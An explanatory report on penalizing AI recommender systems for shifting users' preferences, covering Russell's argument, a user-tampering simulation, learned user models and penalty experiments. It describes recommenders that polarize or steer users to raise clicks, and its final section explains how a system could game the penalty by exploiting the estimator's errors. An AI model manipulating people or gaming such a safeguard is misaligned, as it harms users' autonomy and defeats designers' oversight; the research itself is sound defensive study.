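# Penalizing AI-Induced Shifts in Human Preferences as a Safeguard Against Manipulation

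## What an induced preference shift is and why an AI system may gain from one

A preference-shift penalty is a proposed safeguard against manipulation by AI systems. It lowers a system's score, either during training or when designers choose which system to release, if the system changes what people want. Most of the proposals come from research on recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or articles each user of a platform sees. These programs are usually scored on clicks, likes or viewing time. A program can raise its score by learning what a person already likes, but also by making the person easier to please. The penalty is meant to remove the incentive to change people in this way.

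A policy is the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions from what it has observed. A recommender's policy picks the next items to show a user based on what the user has already seen and clicked. Reward is the number that training maximizes. In reinforcement learning, a system improves its policy by trial and error. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines the aim as the largest expected sum of rewards, with a discount factor that gives less weight to rewards further in the future. Short-sighted training counts only the reward from the next action, while long-horizon training also counts the rewards from many later actions. Recommenders were traditionally short-sighted, but Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe a growing trend toward long-horizon training.

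### A difference between two courses of events

An induced preference shift is the difference between what people come to want under a given policy and what they would have wanted under a comparison policy. If u_t(π) is a person's preferences at time t under policy π, and u_t(π₀) is what they would have been under the comparison policy π₀, the shift is u_t(π) − u_t(π₀).

An induced shift is the difference between a person's preferences after using a system and what they would otherwise have been. For example, a person's taste might be scored from 0 (only interested in cooking) to 1 (only interested in politics). She starts at 0.5, and after three months with a new recommender she is at 0.8. But there was an election during those months, and she would have drifted to 0.6 even with the old recommender. Her taste changed by 0.3, of which the new recommender induced 0.2. A system can also induce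 a shift by keeping her at 0.5 when her taste would otherwise have changed. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so induced shifts have to be estimated with a model or an experiment.

A system's audience can also change because different people start using it, even if no individual user changes. Krueger and colleagues' 2020 work on hidden incentives distinguished systems that alter their users from systems that only attract users who are easier to serve.

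A feed can change a person's behaviour, mood and beliefs as well as her preferences, and Carroll and colleagues cite separate studies for each effect. Someone who learns that her favourite café has closed stops going there because her belief has changed, though she likes its coffee as much as before. Someone who clicks on nothing after an evening of grim news may just be in a low mood. Platforms record behaviour, which is a poor guide to mood, beliefs and preferences. A Stanford-led study, described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), found that the "For You" feed on the social network X treats outrage as interest and selects posts accordingly. A system that infers preferences from clicks will misjudge both what people want and how their wants change.

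### Two topics and a planning horizon

An example with invented numbers shows where the gain comes from. A user likes cooking and politics equally and sees ten items a day. She clicks on five of them when the feed is mixed, but only three when it is all politics, because the repetition bores her. After four days of only politics, however, she comes to prefer it, and from the fifth day she clicks on six items a day. Four days of only cooking would make her prefer cooking, but there is less new cooking material to show, so she would still click on only five.

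Over H days, the mixed feed gets 5H clicks. The politics feed gets 12 clicks in total over its first four days and 6 a day after that, or 6H − 12 clicks when H is at least four.

| Days counted | Clicks, mixed feed | Clicks, politics feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 12 |
| 12 | 60 | 60 |
| 13 | 65 | 66 |
| 30 | 150 | 168 |

The two feeds have the same total clicks after 12 days. Training that counts clicks over fewer than 12 days favours the mixed feed, and training that counts 13 days or more favours giving up eight clicks at the start to create a new preference. In general, if steering takes k days, loses c clicks on each of those days and gains g clicks a day afterwards, it yields more clicks in total once the horizon exceeds k(1 + c/g) days.

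A discount factor has a similar effect. Suppose the system runs indefinitely and each day's clicks count γ times as much as those of the day before. The early loss is then 2(1 − γ⁴)/(1 − γ) and the later gain is γ⁴/(1 − γ), so steering increases the discounted total of clicks when γ⁴ is greater than 2/3, or γ is above roughly 0.904.

The reward counts only clicks, so the calculation is the same whether or not the user is glad of her new interest. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about engagement measures in general, since a system that completely overwrote a person's preferences would still score well as long as the person stayed engaged. They also give two reasons to expect real topics to be unequal in this way: some preferences have more content available to satisfy them, and a strong taste for one kind of content can produce more engagement than a mild interest in several.

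Short-sighted training removes the reason to accept the four-day loss. But a system trained only to get the next click can still shift its users' tastes in a consistent direction by accident.

### Russell's argument

The best-known early statement of this worry is in *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell considers algorithms that maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the platform shows. He argues that changing users so that their clicks become more predictable works better than showing them things they like, and that people with extreme political views are more predictable. He lists a resurgence of fascism and the dissolution of the social contract beneath democracies among the consequences. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, start from this passage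 and liken the problem to the observer effect, because a system that learns people's preferences often changes them in the process.

Russell's argument also applies to systems that don't maximize clicks. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he called this a failure mode of any AI system that tries to satisfy human preferences, because the system can do so by changing the preferences until they are already satisfied. A well-meant reward, such as how content users say they are, would have the same flaw.

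The two-topic example shows that the reward can give a system a reason to change people, but Russell had little evidence that deployed algorithms have already done so on a scale that threatens democracies. In the World Economic Forum interview, he based this claim on mathematical models and said that only the social media companies had access to the facts. A paper he co-wrote that year with Carroll and colleagues states that the degree of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Another reason for doubt is that a crude algorithm might get nearly all of its clicks by matching content to people's existing tastes, which is comparatively easy, whereas changing those tastes is slow and the results are noisy. The platform's algorithm is also only part of the cause. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* attributes many of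 the ills of social media to algorithms and human behaviour acting together.

### The user-tampering simulation

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) used an early simulation to test whether a standard learning algorithm would discover the strategy that Russell described. The simulation trained a recommender to serve political articles to artificial users. In each run, the recommender made 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned one point per click. Each user had a probability of clicking on an article from each source, which the recommender could not see. The "strong left" user's probabilities began at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others. The "moderate left" user's began at 0.3 for left-wing, 0.25 for centrist and 0.1 for right-wing articles. Two right-wing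 users mirrored these, and a centrist user began at 0.4 for centrist articles and 0.2 for each of the others.

Users changed only when they were left-wing or right-wing and received an article from the opposite wing. Their chance of clicking on an article from their own side was then multiplied by a random factor that averaged more than one, up to a ceiling of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on field research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization.

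The recommender had no access to the hidden numbers, only to a running count of what it had shown from each source and what the user had clicked. It learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. Kasirzadeh and Evans used the simple version, without deep neural networks, because it provably approaches the best available policy, which rules out poor learning as an explanation for a harmless result.

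Over 10,000 test runs per user, the policy for left-wing users fell into three phases. During roughly the first quarter of a run, the recommender tried out left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed where the user stood. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often. Right-wing users got the same pattern with left and right reversed. The rule gave the recommender no way to polarize a centrist, so from the start it showed articles close to what that user liked. The same three phases appeared with four users whom the recommender had not encountered in training.

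The trade-off is the same as in the two-topic example. For the strong left user, each right-wing article initially reduces expected clicks by 0.3, so seven or eight of them reduce the total by a little over two. If they bring the user all the way to the ceiling, each of the last fifteen recommendations gets 0.35 more expected clicks than it would have at the start, or about five more in total.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran a crude comparison policy, which recommended sources at random for the first third of the run and then stuck to whichever had done best. It earned about as much as the polarizing policy. They took this to mean that a policy could score well without deliberate polarization, yet repeated retraining kept producing the polarizing one. The comparison is imperfect because about three of the crude policy's ten random recommendations would come from the opposite wing. It therefore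 also polarized its partisan users somewhat and collected part of the benefit.

This result shows that an ordinary algorithm will find a way to gain from shifting users' preferences without anyone pointing it out. It cannot show that real people can be shifted in this way, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built that susceptibility into their artificial users, and they themselves call the environment highly abstracted. They also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. Only the probability of clicking changes in their artificial users, and in a real person that change could reflect a new desire, a new belief or a burst of anger.

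### When is influence manipulation?

Kasirzadeh and Evans call their recommender's behavior manipulation, and few people would object. It is much less clear whether every induced shift counts as manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) characterize manipulation by four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They stop short of defining it because each feature is hard to measure or apply.

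A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. Long horizons give it more opportunity, since no recommender can make a person addicted in a single step. Platforms have considered moving to long-horizon training partly to get rid of clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues note the irony that this makes possible slower forms of manipulation that are harder to detect. But a system may never learn to act on the incentive, and a language model may pick up manipulative habits without it, by imitating human writing.

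Intent, in their usage, does not imply consciousness. A system intends an influence if it behaves as though it were planning or reasoning about how that influence serves an objective. One possible test is whether the system would act differently if its actions affected people differently. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a test of this type, in which a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences. This comparison is easy to make in a simulation but not for a deployed system, and researchers have no agreed measure of intent. But if intent were left out of the definition, a harmful action that a system tried once at random during training would count as manipulation.

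Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It separates manipulation from persuasion, in which people know about the influence and accept it, and from coercion, in which they know about it but don't accept it. It is hard to specify what people must be unaware of for influence to count as covert. For example, a user may know that an algorithm ranks her feed but not what it maximizes. Surveys are of limited help because asking people whether a system changed their behaviour encourages them to say yes.

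Harm is the most contested of the four. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off overall without it. Applying this definition again requires comparing what happened with events that did not happen, and also judging which life is better. When the change is to someone's politics, people will disagree about that judgement along political lines.

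An AI system can therefore change a person's preferences without manipulating that person. Suppose someone asks a recommender to get her to study more mathematics, and after some months she enjoys it. The system caused this shift in her preferences and may well have earned reward for it, but she asked for the influence and is no worse off. Such shifts are not unusual. Russell remarked in the World Economic Forum interview that reading the *Financial Times* changes a person's preferences, so a flat ban on changing them would make no sense.

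Manipulation can also occur without a lasting change in preferences. Telling a traveller about real, recent plane crashes can be enough to keep him from flying, and Carroll and colleagues use this example to show that manipulation can work through true statements. The traveller may still want what he wanted before, and his fear may be gone within a week. A penalty on lasting preference change would apply to the mathematics recommender but not to the crash stories.

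The same incentive could arise for an AI enforcer, a hypothetical powerful AI that would uphold a small set of rules for everyone and otherwise leave people to govern themselves. If its reward rises when people comply with the rules or approve of them, it can gain by making the public more compliant. Russell compares machines that mould preferences to the propaganda that makes people comply with existing power structures. An enforcer would itself be such a power, over people who are supposed to stay free to oppose it.

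## Estimating how a system would change preferences before it is deployed

A designer who wants to penalize induced preference shifts has to estimate them first, ideally before anyone has used the new system. Carroll and colleagues proposed doing this with a user model, which predicts how people's choices and preferences respond to what a system shows them. The model learns rules of preference change from a platform's logs, which record what the platform showed people and what they chose. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead wrote such rules themselves.

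### From choices to preferences

Each user's log records a sequence of slates, or lists of items on offer, and the item the user chose from each. The method represents items and preferences as vectors, or lists of numbers. An item's vector x might record how much cooking and how much politics it contains, and a user's vector u how much she cares about each. The item's value to her is the inner product u·x, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. Her preferences can change at every step, and the platform never observes them.

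Getting from choices to preferences requires a choice model, an assumption about how people with given preferences choose. Carroll and colleagues use the conditional logit model, which is standard in economics. It gives the probability that a user with preferences u picks item x from slate s:

P(x | s, u) = exp(β u·x) / Σ exp(β u·y)

The sum runs over every item y in the slate. β measures how closely the user's choices follow her preferences. At zero she picks at random, and at very high values she almost always picks the item she values most. Suppose a slate contains one politics video and one cooking video, and she values the politics video 0.5 more. She picks it 62% of the time if β is 1 and 88% of the time if β is 4.

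The user model itself is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. From a user's past slates and choices, it produces a belief about her next preferences, which is a probability for each possible u. The choice model converts this belief into a prediction of what she will pick from the next slate:

P(next choice is x) = Σ P(x | next slate, u) × P(u | history)

The sum runs over all possible preferences u. Training adjusts the network to assign a higher probability to the item she picked. The network never receives her true preferences, so its estimates of them improve only because better estimates give better predictions of her choices. This works only if the choice model is right.

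### Simulating a recommender that nobody has used

Designers can then test a new policy on the trained model instead of on users. The simulation starts with a real user's log, from which the model forms a belief about her current preferences. The new policy picks a slate, the model samples a choice from its predicted probabilities, and both are added to her log as if they were real. The model then forms a new belief, and the policy picks another slate. Averaging the beliefs at each step over many runs gives an estimate of her future preferences. For the cooking-and-politics user, designers could simulate both the mixed feed and the politics feed, and the difference between the resulting preferences would be the estimated shift.

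The old recommender may already have changed existing users' preferences, and a simulation that starts today would miss this. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to infer each user's initial preferences from their log. A further network simulates how those preferences would have developed if the user had used a different recommender from the beginning.

### Accuracy on artificial users

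Researchers can't directly observe a real person's preferences to check an estimate, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They represented preferences and items as directions on a circle, and most users' preferences started at around 130 degrees. Users tended to adopt preferences that they expected their feed to satisfy. Those with preferences near 80 degrees, and especially near 270 degrees, chose more consistently and so engaged more. A recommender could therefore increase engagement by shifting users' preferences to 270 degrees, although users shown random content mostly drifted the other way.

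The dataset contained 10,000 simulated trajectories of ten steps each, with 7,500 used for training and 2,500 for testing. As a benchmark, the researchers used exact inference with full knowledge of how the users' preferences changed, which is the best any method could do with the same logs. The learned model predicted the next preferences and choices about as well. It also came close to the benchmark when its choice model used somewhat wrong values of β, but larger errors in β made the results worse. A wrong choice model also predicted choices less accurately, which designers could detect in real logs and use to improve the choice model.

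The next test was to predict how preferences would develop under a recommender that showed random content. The average over 1,000 simulated trajectories was similar to how the preferences of 1,000 artificial users actually developed. But the logged data made this test easier, because in half of the logged trajectories the recommender had shown this same random slate 80% of the time.

The model did much worse on a recommender trained for long-term engagement, which shifted users' preferences far from what they would otherwise have been. One way to measure such a shift is to compare how much users value the items they pick with how much the same users would have valued those items after a random feed. By Carroll and colleagues' figures, the true difference was 8.58 (7.49 against −1.09), while the learned model's estimate was 3.53 (5.58 against 2.05). The model missed more than half of the shift,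 though it still ranked this recommender as worse than one trained with a penalty. A designer could use such estimates to compare recommenders, but it would be risky to set a fixed limit on influence and rely on the model to detect when a recommender exceeds it.

### The same choices can fit different preferences

Suppose a user picks politics over cooking 62% of the time in January and 88% of the time in June. If β was 1 throughout, the extra value she gets from politics rose from 0.5 to 2. But that value could also have stayed at 0.5 while β rose from 1 to 4, which would mean her taste is the same and she chooses less randomly. Both explanations fit her choices equally well. Economists usually fix the scale of the logit model by convention, and *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) examines when such conventions stop being harmless. Setting β to 1 in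 both months would not be harmless here, because it would count the whole change in her choices as a change in preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the two consistent. For example, someone who clicks on posts that outrage her every night may enjoy them, or she may hate them and be unable to resist.

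Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify what she wants. If you reverse both the reward function and the planner (the model of how she turns preferences into choices), you get a person who wants the opposite and always chooses badly. Her behaviour is identical, and the explanation is about as simple. Some absurd explanations, such as that she wants nothing and just happens to act this way, are even simpler than the sensible one. More data would not help, because the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of how the person behaves. Researchers have to add assumptions about what people want or what mistakes they make, and they can't get all of these from observation.

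The result also limits the check that Carroll and colleagues suggest. Poor predictions can reveal a bad choice model, but the check can't distinguish between two models that predict equally well. In their experiment, they knew the correct choice model and restricted the form that beliefs about preferences could take. They acknowledge that several beliefs could produce the same choices, but report that this restriction was enough to recover good estimates for their artificial users.

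It is less clear how much harm a slightly wrong choice model would do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in a model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred preferences. This is compatible with the good result with wrong values of β, because that experiment tested one particular error and the mathematical analysis covers what errors can do in general. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also cites empirical work in which more realistic models of behaviour reduced the errors. Improving the choice model is therefore worthwhile, even though no simple formula will fully describe how people choose.

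One partial remedy is to observe people doing tasks whose goals are known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using such tasks to learn how behaviour relates to preferences. For example, a platform could ask volunteers to find a certain type of video and record their clicks. It would then have to assume that people click the same way when scrolling idly.

Real logs have problems that the artificial ones did not. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) list several in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*: users pay more attention to items at the top of a list, their feedback follows public opinion, and they can't click on what they never saw. A plain logit model would wrongly count some of these effects as user preferences.

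What people see also depends on what they already like. According to *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021), a choice model can still recover the right choice probabilities if it has the correct form and the recorded facts about each person fully account for their preferences. The full history of slates and choices helps, and would remove the problem if the old recommender had selected items using only that history. But recommenders often also use the time of day, the user's location and the device type.

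### Feeds that are missing from the logs

A user model learns from people's reactions to feeds they have seen. If nobody in the logs was shown only politics for four days, we can't tell from the logs whether such a feed would make people more interested in politics, bore them or make them leave. Carroll and colleagues hope that logs from many different recommenders would cover enough cases. Long simulations make the problem worse because the model bases each new prediction partly on the choices it has already simulated.

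Training a new policy on simulated users adds another risk, because training will favour an extreme feed if the simulator wrongly predicts that the feed will get many clicks without changing people's preferences. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), which builds simulated users with realistic daily routines, therefore calls for more validation against human judgements, especially before anyone uses such a simulator to optimize policies that influence people over time.

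Real users can react by closing the app, which is particularly important because the ones who stay may differ from those who leave. The simulated users in the 2022 experiment could not leave and had to pick something from every slate, though the researchers note that a "choose nothing" option would be easy to add.

### Hand-built models of preference change

Researchers can avoid the need for logs by writing down a rule for how preferences change. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. If p is the user's preference vector and q the item she sees, her new preferences point in the direction of

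p + η (p·q) q

and the model then rescales the vector to length one. The number η sets how impressionable she is. With η at 0.1, a user whose liking for an item is 0.5 (on a scale from −1 to 1) will like it at about 0.83 after seeing it ten times. A user who starts at −0.5 will end at about −0.83. Dean and Morgenstern also give conditions under which a recommender can work out a user's initial preferences from her reactions, even though each item it shows her changes them. It can do this because the rule of change is known in advance.

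Hand-built models of preference change are easy to inspect and suit mathematical proofs, but their results depend largely on the rule chosen for how preferences change. Under one such rule, repetition strengthens a taste. Dean and Morgenstern note that boredom has the opposite effect, and there is evidence for both effects. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) takes its rules from psychology, for example from the finding that people come to like what they see often, but leaves estimating the models from real data to future work. Hand-built models can therefore show that a recommender would be dangerous if people changed in a certain way, but they provide no evidence that people do change that way.

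### Experiments and behavioural measures

A platform can also try a recommender on some of its users. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian video platform. For 2 million of them, the platform replaced the personalized feed with random content, the same condition that Carroll and colleagues simulate. Over a month, these users saw 27% fewer "toxic" posts (abusive posts that target minorities) and spent 35% less time on the platform. But when they did see a toxic post, they were 18% more likely to share it. A survey found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups and was precise enough to rule out changes as small as five percentage points.

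Kalra concludes that users were mostly following fixed preferences. If so, a user model that attributes every change in clicks to a change in taste would greatly overestimate how much recommenders change people's tastes. The result is good evidence against large, quick effects of turning personalization off, but weaker evidence about slow effects, since preferences formed over years of personalized feeds might not fade in a month. The users who had seen the most toxic content also cut their use of the platform the most and reported spending more time on other apps, where they may have found similar posts.

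Experiments can measure what people do without a choice model, and random assignment gives a fair comparison. Their main drawback as a safeguard is that some people have to experience the influence before anyone can measure it. A short trial on a small group can limit the harm, but it will miss changes that take longer than the trial to appear.

Designers could instead predict only behaviour, such as clicks, hours of use or topics viewed. They can check these predictions against real logs, but the predictions don't explain why behaviour changes. In Kalra's experiment, users viewed less toxic content because the feed was different. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo (2026) studied a campaign on a short-video platform that reminded users to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and the effect lasted for weeks after the experiment. Luo's explanation is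 that the campaign revealed a strong existing demand for the content it promoted, and the algorithm responded by showing more of it. A purely behavioural measure would show that people were staying up later, but not whether the users or the feed had changed.

### Language models as simulated users

Since about 2023, many researchers have used large language models to simulate users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) applies this method to long-term effects. A language model writes a psychological profile of each user from their real history. In every cycle, it picks an item from the recommender's list, influenced by its memory of recent picks. Many other simulators keep the profile fixed, as *Temporal-Aware User Behaviour Simulation with Large Language Models for Recommender Systems* (Wanyan, Hettiachchi and Ma, 2025) points out, and these can't be of much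 use for predicting preference change. The simulator in that paper updates the profile over time and matches real behaviour better.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed comparison of language models with real people over time in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*. They collected three months of activity by 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, totaling 2.12 million interactions, and asked language models to predict what each user would do next. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, scored 44.55 out of 100. Three human annotators with the same information scored 56.11 on a sample of the tasks. Giving the models longer histories did not consistently improve their predictions. Newer models may well do better.

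The types of error matter more here than the scores. Two of the simulators that Chen and colleagues examined overestimated positive actions such as likes by 40–60%, so they would make almost any recommender look more welcome than it is. Simulated users were also too similar to each other. The variation within one person's behaviour was about 0.29 times the variation between people for real users, but 0.7 to 0.87 times for simulated users. Such a simulator could miss the effects of a recommender that affects only an unusual minority.

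Chen and colleagues also measured how much people's interests changed from one day to the next, on a scale from 0 (the same topics) to 1 (entirely different topics). Real users averaged 0.63 and synthetic ones 0.17, but the synthetic users came from a separate dataset of invented people, so some of the difference may be due to the data. The main test gave the models each user's real history up to the moment of prediction. In a simulation of an untried recommender, the models would have to rely on their own earlier predictions. A direct test would be to forecast users' preferences under a new recommender, deploy it, and compare the forecast with what they came to want. Chen and colleagues leave this kind of interactive evaluation to future work.

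Simulated people can also change their answers when nothing has happened to them. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared them with human respondents who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. The humans switched sides in 8.1% of cases. With one language model, simulated people based on existing methods switched in 14.9–18.1% of cases, and a new method reduced this to 7.4%. Any estimate of an induced shift has to exceed this background noise, and even the human rate is high enough to hide a small shift in a small sample.

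The result of a simulation can depend on which language model plays the people. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, simulated discussions of a disputed policy among people with firm views. GPT-4.1 kept the opposing camps apart, Claude Sonnet 5 kept them partly apart, and with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 the camps dissolved. Without discussion, the simulated people kept to their side for all 20 rounds in each of the five models tested, so a model that holds opinions steady in isolation may still change them unrealistically under influence. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulations matched how real people updated their beliefs only when the simulations started from realistic opinions, and warned that errors may compound as a simulation continues.

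A more basic problem with using these simulated people to estimate cause and effect is that the treatment can change who is being simulated. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to a health coach. If the coach is technical, the language model may start to play a serious athlete, and if the coach speaks in general terms, it may play someone less active. The comparison is then between two different men. Similarly, a model simulating a user who gets a political feed may start to play someone who was always interested in politics. The simulation would then show an induced shift even though nobody's preferences had changed.

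To detect this, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about things the treatment can't affect, such as their race or citizenship. If the answers differ between the two conditions, the simulated population has changed. They found substantial differences in most models and settings they tried. Specifying more about each person in advance often reduced the problem, particularly when the details related directly to the question under study. Adding general facts such as income and education sometimes made it worse.

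## Penalizing or capping the estimated shift

Once designers can estimate how a recommender would change people's preferences, they can use the estimate to restrain the recommender. They can impose a penalty, subtracting a multiple of the estimated shift from the system's reward, or a cap, ruling out any policy whose estimated shift exceeds a fixed limit. Carroll and colleagues built and tested a penalty in 2022, and later researchers have argued for caps.

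### Measuring a shift by what people choose

The 2022 method measures a shift indirectly, through the items people pick. It compares an item's value to the user as she is now with the value it would have had to her after a safe shift, meaning a preference change that designers trust enough to use as a baseline. The measure adds up these differences over time:

D = Σ E[ u_t(π)·x_t − u_t(safe)·x_t ]

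x_t is the item she picks at step t, and u_t(π) and u_t(safe) are her preferences under the new recommender and under the safe shift. E is the average over chance outcomes. D is zero if she would have valued the same items just as much under the safe shift, and large if the recommender has led her to pick and value things she would not otherwise have cared for.

Carroll and colleagues use two safe shifts. The first is no change, so u_t(safe) is always the user's initial preferences. The second is the natural preference shift, which they approximate by showing random content. Suppose she picks a politics video that she now values at 0.8, but would have valued at 0.5 with her initial preferences and at 0.6 after a random feed. This choice adds 0.3 to the first version of D and 0.2 to the second.

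The paper calls D a distance, but unlike a true distance, it can be negative when people pick items that would have suited their safe preferences better than their actual ones. D can also be zero even when preferences have changed a great deal. The researchers note that other measures could replace it.

### From the measure to a training objective

Let A be the total value of the chosen items under the user's actual preferences, which is her engagement. Let I be their value under her initial preferences and N their value under the preferences she would have developed with a random feed. The two versions of D are then A − I and A − N. With penalty weights ν₁ and ν₂, the system maximizes

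A − ν₁(A − I) − ν₂(A − N) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)A + ν₁I + ν₂N

A penalty on both shifts is therefore the same as a weighted average of three evaluations of the same items. The experiments gave A, I and N equal weight, which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3 and an objective of (A + I + N)/3. The politics video in the example would score (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.63. Subtracting a third of each difference from 0.8 gives the same number. The paper reports the sum A + I + N, which is three times the average and ranks policies identically. (Its pseudocode adds D to the reward instead of subtracting it, but this must be a misprint, because it would reward shifts.)

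The formula also limits how heavy the penalty can be. If ν₁ and ν₂ add up to 1, engagement drops out of the objective. If they add up to more than 1, engagement gets a negative weight, and the system would gain by making people dislike the items they pick.

Carroll and colleagues don't claim that any of the three evaluations captures what is good for a user, and they describe the sum of the three as a way of hedging their bets. A system that maximized I alone, for example, might try to stop the user from ever changing. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) calls the reasoning promising but the execution lacking, because the method ignores whether people welcome a change.

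When training runs on simulated users, the user model provides the estimates of A, I and N used to calculate the penalized reward at each step. In the experiments, the recommender could choose from only six types of slate, each concentrated on a different region of the circle of preferences. The discount factor was 0 for short-sighted training and 0.99 for long-horizon training.

### Results with perfect knowledge of users

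In the first test, the researchers trained and scored the recommenders using the true rules for how their artificial users' preferences changed, so errors in a learned user model could not affect the results. The scores are totals over a run, averaged over 1,000 runs, with standard errors below 0.1. Subtracting I and N from A gives the last two rows.

| | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Long-horizon, penalty |
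|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement (A) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value under initial preferences (I) | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value under random-feed preferences (N) | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |
| D from initial preferences | 3.72 | 7.57 | 2.59 | −0.93 |
| D from random-feed preferences | 3.70 | 8.58 | 3.10 | 0.71 |

Long-horizon training without a penalty got the most engagement, but from items that the same users would have valued at slightly below zero at the start. The penalty removed nearly all of this shift in preferences, but it also reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few platforms would agree. A platform that still uses short-sighted training would lose only about 8%, because its engagement would start at 5.71.

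Short-sighted training without a penalty still produced a D of about 3.7 on both versions, almost half the long-horizon figure from initial preferences. Adding the penalty reduced the shift and also raised engagement to 6.20, which is possible because short-sighted training doesn't maximize total engagement. The researchers describe how penalized short-sighted systems behave as somewhat arbitrary, so the gain may not carry over to other settings. Still, this system lost only 17% of the highest engagement score while roughly doubling the sum.

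The penalized systems were trained on the sum, so it is not an independent test of the penalty. The score of 16.05 shows that training worked and that a policy with little measured shift and moderate engagement existed. Plots of the users' preferences are somewhat better evidence. The unpenalized long-horizon system drove almost everyone into one region of the circle, while the penalized one kept users closer to their initial preferences and to those they would have under a random feed. But the researchers designed the environment so that a long-horizon system would benefit from shifting preferences, and they acknowledge that not every real setting will be like this.

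### Results with learned users

A real platform would have to train and evaluate its recommender with a learned user model. The second test therefore compared long-horizon recommenders trained on the original artificial users with others trained on a learned model of those users. It scored each recommender twice, once with the users' true preferences and once with the model's estimates of them.

| System | True sum | Estimated sum |
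|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the original users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalty, trained on the original users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty, trained in simulation | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalty, trained in simulation | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalized system trained in simulation scored 15.52 with the true preferences, only 3% less than the one trained on the original users. Its engagement was 5.48, 14% lower than the 6.40 for the unpenalized system also trained in simulation.

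The estimates also put both penalized systems well above both unpenalized ones, which is the comparison that matters most to a designer. The estimates reversed the order of the two penalized systems, so Carroll and colleagues' statement that they preserved the order of the policies isn't quite true. Those two systems were close together, so the mistake would have mattered little.

The absolute scores are less reliable. The estimate for the unpenalized system trained in simulation was more than twice the true figure (7.17 against 3.36). Most of the error came from N, the value of the items under random-feed preferences, which the model estimated at 1.48 when the true value was −1.83. The estimates of engagement and of value under initial preferences were much more accurate.

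N is probably the hardest of the penalty's three inputs to estimate, because it depends on a feed the user didn't see. In a separate test, the network that predicts preferences under such a feed did somewhat worse than the other networks. The researchers suggest that errors in the inferred initial preferences carried over into the prediction, and that the change of feed made the task harder.

### How a system could game the measure

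Training with a penalty rewards a system for reducing the measured shift, and the system can sometimes do this without reducing the real shift.

The user model's errors create one such opportunity. Suppose a thousand possible feeds would all shift preferences by the same amount, but the model's estimates of those shifts vary at random. Training that minimizes the estimated shift will select the feed whose shift the model underestimates most. The more feeds it searches, the larger this underestimate is likely to be.

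The 2022 results don't show this effect. The true score of the penalized system trained in simulation was slightly higher than its estimate. The large overestimate for the unpenalized system isn't an example of gaming either, since that system was trained only on engagement, which the model estimated almost correctly (6.49 against 6.40). But the experiment used only six types of slate, which left much less room to exploit errors than a platform with millions of videos would.

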